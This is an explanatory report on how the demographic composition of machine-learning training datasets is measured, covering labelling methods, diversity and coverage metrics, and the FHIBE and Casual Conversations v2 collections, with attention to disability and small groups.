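# Measuring Demographic Diversity in Training Datasets: Estimation Methods and Their Limits for People with Disabilities and Small Groups

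## What is counted, and who says what group a person belongs to

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns, such as photographs with captions, recorded speech, web pages, medical scans or records of past loans. Most contain people or people's words. The *composition* of a dataset is the share of its people, images or texts that belongs to each demographic group. An *attribute* is a characteristic used to sort people into those groups, such as age, gender, race or disability. "Women make up 35% of the people in this dataset" describes composition. The percentage depends on what whoever calculates it counts as one person and how they decide that a person is a woman.

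### Who wants the figure, and why it is rarely on record

Developers want to know the composition of their data because a model may work badly for people unlike those it learned from. Bender and Friedman, in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), point to early cases in which programs that tag parts of speech or transcribe speech did better for speakers who resembled those in the training data. Auditors, who examine a system for bias, want to know whether a fault comes from the data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), traced one such link in a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. In two families of image models, gender bias varied across the words tested, and the way the collection paired women and men with those words accounted for 60–70% of that variation.

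Regulators now also ask whom a dataset represents. In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act requires training data for high-risk AI systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and to have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used (European Commission, *Article 10*). This requirement does not apply yet. For the systems in Annex III, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring, it starts on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI recommends data that represent the intended patients by race, ethnicity, sex and age, according to Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). MedTech Dive reports that device makers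 should also describe the demographic characteristics of their datasets in the summaries they publish.

Few large datasets hold the information that would answer these requests. The images in LAION-400M and their short descriptions come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and nobody asked the people pictured anything about themselves. Girrbach and colleagues call the lack of demographic labels a "major barrier" to research on where bias comes from. Text from the web has the same gap. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021) is a collection of social media comments in several languages, labelled for aggression and bias. Its makers could establish only which language the commenters used. They assume that many commenters are Indian or Bangladeshi, but say they have no data to support this.

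Even organisations that deal with people directly often lack demographic records about them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual causes: European privacy law restricts collecting data such as ethnic origin, US credit rules often stop lenders from asking about race or sex, and some people prefer not to answer.

### People, appearances, images and words

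An invented example shows how much the unit of counting matters. A sports club has sixteen members, four of whom use wheelchairs, and a collection of ten photographs. One photograph shows all sixteen members. The other nine are portraits, six of the same wheelchair racer and three of members who do not use wheelchairs. One caption contains the word "wheelchair".

| What is counted (illustrative numbers) | Wheelchair users | Total | Share |
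|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| Appearances, one for each person in each photograph | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| Photographs that show at least one wheelchair user | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| Captions that mention a wheelchair | 1 | 10 | 10% |

All four shares are correct. The 70% fairly measures how often a wheelchair appears in the pictures a model is trained on, but six of those seven pictures show the same athlete, so they vary far less than the figure suggests. A model that learns to connect words with pictures will have only one example that links the word "wheelchair" to a picture.

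The same thing happens in real data. *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (2019) examined French radio and television recordings used to train speech recognition. Women were 831 of the 2,506 speakers, or 33.16%, but had only 22.57% of the speaking time. Part of the reason is that anchors, who were under 4% of the speakers, had more than a third of the speaking time, and women were a smaller share of anchors than of speakers overall. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023), a list of questions for makers of speech data, therefore asks for the number of hours, speakers and words.

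Girrbach and colleagues counted appearances of people in LAION-400M. Software drew a rectangle, or bounding box, around every figure it could find, 276.8 million in all. They then dropped any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels were unreliable for boxes that small. This excluded more than a quarter of the detected figures and left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. About 42% of the remaining boxes show men and 35% show women. The rest are labeled "mixed", for a box that contains people of different genders, or "unclear". If those are left out of the total, the share for men rises to about 55%. Both men and women appear in 17% of the images. The number of different people in the collection is unknown, and a film star may be counted once for each of thousands of photographs.

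### Depicted, writing, speaking, annotating

A captioned photograph involves at least two people, the one in the picture and the one who wrote the caption, and often a third who added labels later. Their demographics may differ. For language data, Bender and Friedman distinguish the *speaker*, who produced the words in speech or writing, the *annotator*, who transcribes or labels them, and the *curator*, who chose what to include. They ask for separate demographic descriptions of speakers and annotators, both covering age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. The only entry related to disability is the presence of disordered speech, which is listed for speakers but not for annotators. The scheme does not cover people in pictures or people whom a text is about, so a dataset's makers have to describe them separately.

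The people who write a dataset's text, the people it targets, and the people who label it can be very different groups. *DoDo Learning* (2023) collected English-language tweets about British footballers and members of Parliament to train software that detects abuse. The writers are Twitter users with an interest in sport or politics, and the targets are the footballers and politicians. The annotators who decided which footballer tweets count as abuse came mostly from Venezuela (56% in one set and 64% in the other), with the United States a distant second. A composition figure for the writers alone would leave these annotators out. The documentation for ComMA describes its handful of annotators individually but contains almost no information about the people who wrote the comments.

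### Three ways to get a label

Once the unit and the role are clear, someone has to assign each person to a group. A *self-reported attribute* is one the person states. A *perceived attribute* is one an annotator or a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) assigns from how the person looks or sounds. An *inferred attribute* is one somebody predicts from other records about the person, such as their name and address.

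Self-reported, annotated and inferred labels can differ for the same person. Carla Jennings, an invented example, describes herself as Black. An annotator who sees only her photograph marks her as Hispanic. An analyst who has only her surname and postcode looks up how people with that surname in that area usually describe themselves. Suppose the result matches a worked example in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), with probabilities of 73% White, 22% Black, 4% Asian or Pacific Islander and 1% Hispanic. If the analyst assigns everyone to their most probable group, Jennings is counted as White. If the analyst keeps the probabilities, she adds 0.73 of a person to the White total and 0.22 to the Black total. According to Bogen, organisations use both methods.

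Which kind of label is better depends on the research question. Bogen reports that experts strongly recommend self-reported data, because other kinds are less likely to match people's lives. But discrimination is often based on what other people see, so a study of it may need the perceived attribute even where that differs from the person's own answer. Sexual orientation, gender identity and some disabilities are not visible in a photograph, so perceived labels for them are guesses.

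### Real people and representations of people

Bogen's guide for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation, begins by distinguishing measurements of real people from measurements of representations. The first kind can test whether a lender offers women worse terms than men, or whether an insurer denies more claims from patients with disabilities. Representations are depictions of people, or references to them, that need not be traceable to any particular individual. Measuring them can show, for example, whether an image search for "CEO" returns mostly men. This distinction affects every later choice, and the guide sorts the available methods by it.

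| Subject of the measurement | Family of methods | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | Collection | Asks people to state their own attributes |
| | Observation and inference | Assigns attributes by appearance, or predicts them from other data |
| | Proxies and surrogate characteristics | Compares groups on a related variable without labelling individuals |
| | Auxiliary datasets | Links or compares the data with an outside source that has the attributes |
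| | Cohort discovery | Searches for clusters of people with bad outcomes, without naming the groups |
| Representations | Keywords and terms | Builds lists of words connected with each group |
| | Observation and labelling of content | Labels the apparent traits of unidentified people in pictures, sound or text |
| Either | Synthetic data | Tests with artificial examples |
| | Exploratory analysis | Studies a system's data and errors and reasons about whom they affect |
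| | Qualitative research | Talks with the people who use the system or feel its effects |

Bogen covers bias in AI systems generally, so some of these methods don't measure a dataset's demographic composition. Cohort discovery, for example, can find a cluster of badly served users without showing which demographic groups they belong to.

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that stands in for an attribute nobody recorded. Bogen distinguishes using a proxy from inferring the attribute. For example, an analyst may find and report that people who switch on an app's accessibility features have more trouble with the app. If the analyst calls these people "disabled users", they are inferring that each person is disabled, which is wrong for anyone who simply likes larger text.

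Most photographs in LAION-400M show real people who could, in principle, say which group they belong to, but the labeller has only the picture, so the label describes how a person appears in it. The 35% above is the share of figures that a classifier labelled as women, and Girrbach and colleagues state that their labels record appearance, not identity. Bogen asks practitioners to keep the two separate in what they publish, including in chart captions.

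### Four statistical terms

*Prevalence* is the true share of a population or dataset that belongs to a group. Suppose a dataset has one photograph each of 1,000 people, 50 of whom are 70 or older. The prevalence of that age group is 5%.

*Sensitivity* is the share of a group's members whom a labelling method correctly marks as members. If an age group has 50 members and an annotator who guesses ages from photographs picks out 40 of them, the sensitivity is 80%.

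*Specificity* is the share of non-members whom the method correctly leaves unmarked. If the annotator leaves 931 of the 950 younger people unmarked, the specificity is 98%. The annotator wrongly marks the other 19, which brings the total marked to 59. The reported share is then 5.9%, which is too high even though the annotator missed a fifth of the people who belong in the group.

A *confidence interval* is a range computed from a sample so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value at a stated rate, often 95%. Girrbach and colleagues had one person check the software's boxes in 200 images, and the checker judged 82.5% of the images correct. If the 200 were a random sample, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 88% for the whole collection. The interval accounts only for chance in which images were selected, so if the checker was too lenient,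 the true share could easily lie outside it.

### Composition and performance

Even an accurate composition figure does not show how well a model will work for a group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how a group's share of the training data affects performance. They took models already trained on a random part of a dataset and trained them further on equal-sized sets of new data in which the group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. The share made no difference for some groups but mattered a good deal for others. A chest X-ray model performed equally well on older patients' images whether the further training included only older patients or none. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training left that source out.

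Alloula and colleagues suggest that a group's share of the data matters when a model represents two groups very differently internally, so that what it learns about one does not carry over to the other. However, the first round of training included members of each group, so the result for older patients is not evidence that a model can do without data from a group altogether.

Other researchers have found that a model's performance on each group closely tracks that group's share of the training data. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chest X-ray model did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were under-represented in the training data. The study compared age groups within one model without varying their shares, so it cannot separate the effect of scarce data from the possibility that some patients'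 scans are harder to read.

A group's overall share of a dataset can also miss important patterns in where the group appears. A collection could be exactly half women and still show women in nearly every picture captioned "nurse". Girrbach and colleagues used as their predictor the proportion of women in LAION-400M images whose captions contain a given word, rather than the overall proportion of men to women. When they tried the same analysis for race, the result was inconclusive because the words appeared too rarely with people the classifier had labelled as anything other than White.

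## Diversity, balance, representativeness and coverage

Assigning the people in a dataset to groups and counting them gives a list of shares. Dataset makers often sum up such a list by calling their data "diverse", but they mean different things by the word. *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their makers had presented as diverse. The makers of 58 of them used diversity to mean variety in content, such as objects, scenes or vocabulary. The makers of only 16 defined it by the people represented in the data.

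Even when it refers to people, "diverse" can stand for at least four aims:

- *Variety*: every group on a chosen list appears in the data.
- *Balance*: all groups have equal shares.
- *Representativeness*: the shares match those of a *reference population*, the population with which someone compares the dataset.
- *Coverage*: every group, or every combination of groups, has at least a stated minimum number of examples.

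An international standard, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)*, also lists balance, diversity and representativeness as separate characteristics of data.

### One dataset, four tests

Suppose a company records 1,000 speakers to train a speech recognition system for a country with five regions. It records 300 people from the North, 300 from the South, 200 from the East, 190 from the West and 10 from the Islands. The country's population has the same proportions, so 1% of its people are islanders.

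| Aim | Test (illustrative numbers) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | All five regions appear | Passes |
| Balance | Each region has 20% of speakers | Fails: shares run from 1% to 30% |
| Representativeness | Shares match the country's | Passes exactly |
| Coverage | At least 30 speakers from each region | Fails: 10 islanders |

If the company records 200 people from each region instead, the dataset passes on variety, balance and coverage but now fails on representativeness, because islanders are 20% of the speakers and 1% of the country. Recording 3,000 people in proportion to each region's population would include 30 islanders and pass every test except balance. No dataset can be both balanced and representative here, because the regions have unequal populations. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) uses US Census data to demonstrate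 a related conflict between samples that span the range of possible inputs and samples that copy the target population.

### Turning shares into one number

Several common indices of demographic diversity come from ecology, where researchers count species. The simplest is *richness*, the number of groups present. The others also depend on the size of each group.

*Shannon entropy* measures how uncertain one would be about the group of a person picked at random. To calculate it, multiply each group's share p by the natural logarithm of p, add the results and change the sign:

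H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the company's original 1,000 speakers, the five terms are 0.361, 0.361, 0.322, 0.316 and 0.046, which add up to an entropy of 1.406. Entropy is 0 if everyone belongs to one group. With five groups, its maximum is ln 5, or about 1.609, when all the groups are the same size.

The *Simpson index* is the chance that two people picked at random (putting the first back before picking the second) belong to the same group:

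D = Σ pᵢ²

Here D is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.0361 + 0.0001 = 0.2562. A lower value means more diversity.

Neither the entropy H nor the Simpson index D is easy to interpret, so ecologists convert each to an *effective number of groups*, the number of equally large groups that would give the same value. This number is e^H = 4.08 for entropy and 1/D = 3.90 for the Simpson index.

Both are *Hill numbers*, a family of measures with one adjustable setting, the order q. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, give a formula that is equivalent to

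(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0, this is richness. As q approaches 1, it becomes the entropy version, and at q = 2 it is 1/D. Rare groups count less as q increases. When q is infinite, only the largest group matters, and the result is 1 divided by its share.

### A group disappears

Suppose the company loses the ten islanders' recordings and replaces them with recordings of ten more speakers from the West. The shares change from 30, 30, 20, 19 and 1% to 30, 30, 20, 20 and 0%.

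| Effective number of groups (illustrative) | With 1% islanders | With no islanders | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 (richness) | 5 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Order 0.5 | 4.32 | 3.96 | 0.36 |
| Order 1 (entropy) | 4.08 | 3.92 | 0.16 |
| Order 2 (Simpson) | 3.90 | 3.85 | 0.06 |
| Infinite order | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |

Losing a whole region lowers the entropy version by only 4% and the Simpson version by 1.5%. The islanders had contributed just 0.0001 to the Simpson index. If the company had kept them and moved ten percentage points from the South to the North, the Simpson version would have fallen to 3.62, a drop about five times as large.

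Evenness scores can improve when a dataset loses a group. The *Shannon evenness index* divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of groups present, so a perfectly balanced dataset scores 1. It rises from 0.87 to 0.99 when the islanders disappear, because the formula no longer counts them and the four remaining groups are closer in size.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, compared such measures on 20 datasets of facial expressions, using software to guess the age, race and gender of each face. They recommend an effective number together with an evenness score. They fault richness because one added example can change it, and the ratio between the largest and smallest groups because it depends too heavily on the smallest group. They also found that this ratio can give absurd results. JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women,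 gets the best possible score for gender because women are both its largest and its smallest gender group.

This advice makes sense for ranking datasets by overall balance, but an index that is robust in this way also changes little when a small group is lost. Anyone who cares about small groups therefore needs the number of people in each group, including groups with none, alongside any index.

### Distance from a reference population

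A *divergence* measures how far a dataset's shares are from those of a reference population. One common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With r for a group's share of the reference population and p for its share of the dataset, it is

Σ rᵢ ln(rᵢ / pᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical. It is infinite for the dataset without islanders, because the islanders' term divides 0.01 by zero. If the analyst swaps the dataset and the population in the formula, the islanders' term drops out and the divergence is only about 0.01. A published divergence therefore means little unless its author states the order in which the formula compares the two.

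*Total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, avoids this problem. But it is 0.01 for the dataset without islanders and 0.20 for the balanced dataset, which has 200 speakers from each region. By this measure, the dataset without islanders is twenty times closer to the country's regional shares.

### Counting against a threshold

A coverage test looks at numbers of people, so a large group cannot make up for a small one. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, define a *pattern* as a set of values for one or more attributes, with the rest left open. "Widowed Hispanics", for example, fixes marital status and race but allows any age or sex. The pattern's coverage is the number of people who match it:

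cov(P) = number of people in the dataset who match P

The pattern is covered if cov(P) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold the analyst chooses. Asudeh and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of about 30, and advice that surveys include 20 to 50 people in each minor subgroup. These figures come from statistics, where the aim is to estimate averages. A complex model may need far more examples.

If a pattern has too few records, so does every narrower pattern within it. The method therefore lists only the broadest gaps, those that would stop being gaps if any one of their attributes were left open. Asudeh and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, records of 6,889 criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had published. With a threshold of 10 records, each value of sex, age, race and marital status was covered on its own, but there were 65 broadest gaps, 19 of which involved just two attributes.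 For example, only two people in the data were both widowed and Hispanic.

Someone who knows the subject then has to remove impossible or irrelevant combinations. The method looks for the smallest set of new people to recruit to fill the remaining gaps, since one person can help fill several.

### Scores that need no labels

All the measures so far require a group label for each person. The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, needs only a way to compare items. An analyst calculates it in four steps:

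1. Choose a similarity function that scores any two items, usually from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).
2. Score every pair of the n items and enter the results in an n-by-n table.
3. Divide each entry by n and calculate the table's eigenvalues, n numbers that are never negative and add up to 1.
4. Treat the eigenvalues λ as if they were group shares, and calculate an effective number: exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

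Two photographs score 2 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. If their similarity is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75.

The score can also use labels. Suppose an analyst gives two speakers a similarity of 1 if they come from the same region and 0 otherwise. Pasarkar and Dieng proved that the eigenvalues then equal the regions' shares, so the score for the original 1,000 speakers would be 4.08, the same as the effective number of order 1. But the analyst would have to know every speaker's region.

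Without such labels, the similarity function compares something else, such as pixels, and the score measures how much that varies. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) calculated Vendi Scores for a large public collection of chest X-rays, using three kinds of similarity.

| Images included | Pixel values | Directions of edges | Features from an image-recognition model |
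|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 2.96 | 28.49 | 5.24 |
| Women only | 3.09 | 27.46 | 5.19 |
| Men only | 2.75 | 21.94 | 5.07 |
| One make of scanner only (Philips) | 2.87 | 23.50 | 6.07 |

The Vendi Score computed from pixel values is higher for the X-rays of women alone than for those of women and men together. When it is computed from the image-recognition model's features, it is higher for X-rays from a single make of scanner than for the full collection. A high Vendi Score therefore does not show that a dataset is demographically diverse.

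Other label-free scores have similar problems. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures computed from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each item. They changed one component of diversity at a time: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, or how different the categories were. None of the measures responded to one component alone. When the embeddings captured writing style, the measures could not detect variety in meaning.

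The standard Vendi Score can also miss small groups. In an example by Pasarkar and Dieng, the score was about 3 for a collection with four classes, one of them very rare. Versions with an order below 1 did better, but they still need a similarity function that separates the rare group from the others.

### Diversity as something to define and validate

Zhao and colleagues argue that dataset makers should treat diversity the way social scientists treat intelligence, as a *construct*, or abstract quality that researchers cannot observe directly. Measurement theory, the framework social scientists use to measure such qualities, requires researchers to define the construct, choose observable indicators for it, and check the measurements for reliability and validity.

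For the speech dataset, the definition might be "adults who grew up in each of the five regions, with at least 30 from each". The indicator could be each speaker's answer to a question about where they went to school. To check reliability, the company could repeat the recruitment and see whether the regional mix stayed similar. To check validity, it could test whether a second measure of regional origin gives similar results (*convergent validity*) and whether its measure is uncorrelated with something unrelated, such as microphone quality (*discriminant validity*).

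Zhao and colleagues found that the makers of only 52.9% of 135 datasets explicitly justified the need for diverse data. The makers of 48.5% evaluated their data by testing a model on it. A model can do well by exploiting accidental patterns, so a good result is weak evidence of diversity. Zhao and colleagues also reject the assumption that a dataset becomes diverse simply by growing.

Even in a well-documented dataset, the indicator used to measure diversity may not match the definition. Segment Anything sought geographic diversity in its collection of 11 million images, and inferred the country in each picture by using software to find place names in the caption. Zhao and colleagues point out that "Georgia" may mean the country or the American state, and that country totals hide differences within a country.

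Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing a new dataset's diversity with established scores such as the Vendi Score, using embeddings suited to the chosen definition of diversity. The X-ray results show how much the comparison depends on the choice of embeddings. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach adds to documentation work that the field already undervalues. They do not prescribe a definition of diversity, so the dataset's makers still have to choose the groups and the comparison population.

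### Choosing the categories and the population

The choice of categories can change the result even when the speakers stay the same. If the company merges the Islands with the West, the shares become 30, 30, 20 and 20%. Every group then passes the threshold of 30, and the effective number is 3.92, the same as when the islanders were missing. If the company keeps the Islands separate and splits the North in half, the effective number rises from 4.08 to 5.02.

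These effects are a reason to choose the categories before looking at the data, and to base them on differences that matter for the system. Those differences may not be the ones that first come to mind. When Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident what makes a set of chest X-rays diverse, the resident named the scanner and did not initially mention patient demographics.

The choice of reference population matters just as much. The speech dataset matches the country perfectly, but it would be a poor match for the callers if the company used it for a ferry-booking line where 40% of them are islanders. The EU and US texts described earlier point to comparing a dataset with the people on whom the system will be used.

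Some researchers use equal shares as the reference. *Biased Heritage* (2025) measures representational bias by comparing a dataset with an "unbiased" version in which all groups are equally represented, a method it takes from *DSAP* (2023), which compares the demographic profiles of datasets. By that standard, a dataset that exactly matches the country's population is biased unless the groups are the same size. The score is useful for measuring imbalance, but calling it bias assumes that balance is the right aim.

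*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) describes the word "representative" as ambiguous and long contested. In practice, nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes. Official sources give different figures for disability, so the same dataset may match one and fall short of another.

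### Proportional matching or deliberate over-sampling

Proportional matching suits a dataset that is meant to describe a population. Averages calculated from the dataset need no adjustment, and a test set with the same proportions as the population estimates how often a system will fail across all its users. But proportional matching is an expensive way to reach small groups, because the company would have to record 20,000 people to get 200 islanders.

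Over-sampling means deliberately including more of a small group than its population share. *Representation Matters* (2021) supports choosing group shares to suit the system's goals, as part of designing the dataset. An analyst can still recover population figures by weighting each person by their group's population share divided by its dataset share. In the balanced dataset, each islander would have a weight of 0.05 and each northerner a weight of 1.5. But if a dataset has only ten islanders, weighting them more heavily cannot add accents or ways of speaking that those ten lack, and neither can copying their recordings twenty times.

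Asudeh and colleagues tested how adding members of a small group to the training data affects a model's accuracy for that group. They trained a simple model on the COMPAS data to predict whether people had reoffended, and set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women for testing. With no Hispanic women in the training data, the model was right about fewer than half of those 20. Its accuracy for them improved as the training data included 20, 40, 60 and then all 80 of the remaining women, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout, so it did not reveal the problem. With only 20 women in the test, each one changes the group's accuracy by five percentage points, so the exact pattern of improvement is uncertain.

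Over-sampling does not always help. Alloula and colleagues review several studies in which balancing the groups made models much fairer, and others in which adding images of women did not improve accuracy on women. In their own tests with two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing by the angle or type of X-ray raised average accuracy across groups by about three percentage points. They warn that people could misuse such findings to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups.

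For a system that has to work for everyone, a minimum number of examples from each group is a better first target than equal or proportional shares. Experiments for each group are needed to determine whether more examples would improve the model. The test data needs the minimum too, because ten islanders are too few to show whether the system works for islanders.

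## Asking people: self-report, missing answers and legal limits

A minimum number of examples from each group is useful only if someone can tell who belongs to the group, and the most direct way to find out is to ask. Sony did so for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of photographs it built to test image software for bias. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers who guess race or gender from a picture can entrench stereotypes and hurt the people they mislabel, and that their errors carry over into any analysis that uses the labels. People who fill in a form also know what the dataset's makers will record about them.

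Self-reported answers have errors of their own, however, and some people do not answer at all.

### How an honest answer can still mislead

A form usually offers a fixed list of answers, and the list affects the count. Sony's FHIBE and Meta's Casual Conversations v2, a 2023 video collection, recorded disability in six categories.

| FHIBE | Casual Conversations v2 |
|---|---|
| Hearing difficulty | Hearing |
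| Vision difficulty | Vision |
| Cognitive difficulty | Cognitive, learning or neurodiversity |
| Ambulatory difficulty (walking) | Physical mobility or dexterity |
| Self-care difficulty | Speech |
| Independent living difficulty | Use of assistive technology |

A contributor who stammers and has no other disability fits Meta's "speech" heading, but would probably choose "none of the above" on Sony's form. The two forms could therefore produce different disability rates for the same group of people. Sony's headings match those of the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which also has gaps.

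Free-text answers help with this. Meta let participants give some information in their own words and in their preferred language. FHIBE offered a free-text box for attributes such as nationality and eye colour, but not for disability. It recorded these answers as "Not Listed" and kept the text private.

Wording matters too. A woman who has gradually lost her hearing may report a "hearing difficulty" and still answer no to "Are you disabled?"

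Fear of disclosure affects which questions a dataset's makers ask. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns because people share them publicly more often than their gender identity or sex at birth, and disclosing those can put some people at risk. They asked for ancestry by world region because racial categories differ between countries and some countries, such as France, restrict the collection of racial data. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) acknowledges that some people have ties to many regions and others do not know their family's origins. Asking for ancestry also makes it impossible to calculate from FHIBE's labels what share of its people identify as Black or Hispanic.

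Answers also go out of date. Participants could submit old photographs, so FHIBE's images run from May 2011 to January 2024. Sony asked for most attributes separately for each image, as they were at the time of the photograph. Someone who became deaf in 2018 would report no hearing difficulty for a picture from 2015. This is sensible, but it relies on people remembering their attributes from up to twelve years earlier.

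Nobody can check most of the answers. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) states that Sony took attributes such as age and pronouns at face value. The supplement lists consistency scores between 0.98 and 1.00 for ancestry, age, pronouns and disability, from a test in which workers processed the same 70 images several times. However, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) explains that the workers who checked quality could not change these answers, and that Sony could look only for systematic errors. The high scores probably mean that everyone passed on the same answer, and they are not evidence that the answer was true.

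Agreement was much lower for apparent skin tone, which checkers could judge from the photograph. Labels from Sony's own specialists had agreement scores of 0.53 and 0.48 with those from two data vendors, where 1 is complete agreement. Sony generally treated scores above 0.75 as acceptable.

### How recruitment shaped FHIBE

FHIBE is an evaluation set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Its terms of use forbid training a model on it, except for tools that detect or reduce bias. Recruiting people and recording who they are would pose the same problems for a training set.

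Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. Five age bands, two sets of pronouns and five world regions would give 50 combinations. Equal groups would have put 20% of the total in each age band and each region, but the supplement's counts are far from that. These are counts of appearances, so each of the 623 images showing two people adds two to the total of 10,941.

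| Group | Share if all 50 groups were equal | Appearances | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 20% | 6,057 | 55.4% |
| Aged 30–39 | 20% | 2,468 | 22.6% |
| Aged 40–49 | 20% | 1,031 | 9.4% |
| Aged 50–59 | 20% | 901 | 8.2% |
| Aged 60 or over | 20% | 484 | 4.4% |
| African ancestry | 20% | 5,249 | 48.0% |
| Asian ancestry | 20% | 4,362 | 39.9% |
| European ancestry | 20% | 929 | 8.5% |
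| American ancestry | 20% | 713 | 6.5% |
| Oceanian ancestry | 20% | 96 | 0.9% |
| She/her/hers | 50% | 5,037 | 46.0% |
| He/him/his | 50% | 5,825 | 53.2% |

The ancestry shares add up to more than 100% because people could choose several regions. Only the pronouns were close to balanced. Hutiri and Hoag attribute the gap to crowdsourcing. Sony set diversity targets for the collection as a whole and hired data vendors, who recruited paid workers online. The vendors could supply only people they could reach. Of the images, 71.5% came from lower-middle-income economies and 0.3% from low-income ones.

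Sony's rules narrowed the pool further. Participants had to:

- be adults under the law of the country where they lived;
- live outside mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and the US states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington;
- answer at least two of three multiple-choice questions in English correctly, with two attempts;
- own or have access to a digital camera or phone released in 2011 or later, with at least 8 megapixels.

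All four states have laws that cover biometric data, which may be why Sony left them out. The English test was meant to ensure that people understood the form well enough to give informed consent, but translated forms would have done this too and reached more people.

Sony also accepted no images from "vulnerable adults", meaning people whose ability to protect themselves from neglect, abuse or violence could be significantly impaired by disability, illness or cognitive impairment. It told vendors not to help participants sign up or submit images, beyond tutorials and general technical support, so that nobody would feel pressured or rushed. These rules protect people, but they could also exclude a man with a learning disability who can decide for himself if someone explains the form, or a blind woman who needs help with an upload page that her screen reader cannot handle. A low disability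 rate in FHIBE would partly reflect these rules.

Checks for fraud then changed the composition again. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images of 1,718 people because they suspected that the senders were not the people pictured. The removed images were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry, all groups FHIBE already had too few of. Some of these images may have been genuine. For example, if an automated search found one picture of a person online, the researchers removed all of that person's pictures, even though many people post photographs of themselves.

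Xiang and colleagues suggest that pay may have contributed. Vendors paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, which gave people a reason to pretend to belong to them. Paying disabled contributors extra would create the same risk, and a photograph often wouldn't help verify that someone was disabled.

### Disability answers in the two collections

Sony's question about disability was optional. Participants could tick several difficulties, "none of the above" or "prefer not to say". Sony publishes the answers only as totals, because anyone who registers can download the photographs, and a disability label on each one would reveal health information about a recognisable person. Users of FHIBE can therefore compare a model's errors by age, pronouns, ancestry or skin tone but not by disability. Sony holds the individual answers, so it could make that comparison itself and publish the results,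 as long as it withheld any based on very few people.

Meta, by contrast, released disability labels for individual participants in its Casual Conversations v2 dataset. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. Each participant answered a simple question for about a minute and read a passage aloud. Researchers can use the labels to test models, but the licence forbids training on them.

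Most participants were under 40, and the median age was 25 in India and 34 in the United States. India had a much higher ratio of men to women than the other countries. None of the videos came from Africa or Europe.

The disability labels in Casual Conversations v2 may not distinguish people who answered "no" from people who skipped the question. All the self-reported fields were optional, yet Meta's page describing the release, *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023), lists disability labels for all 5,567 participants. In the sample record that Porgali and colleagues print, each of the six disability headings is either true or false, with no separate value for a skipped question. If Meta stored skipped questions as "false", some of the people who appear to have no disability simply did not answer, and any disability rate calculated from the labels would be too low. Porgali and colleagues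 show disability by country in a chart but give no overall rate in the text.

Meta also says that human validators verified all the labels, but it does not explain how they could verify someone's age or hearing from a one-minute video.

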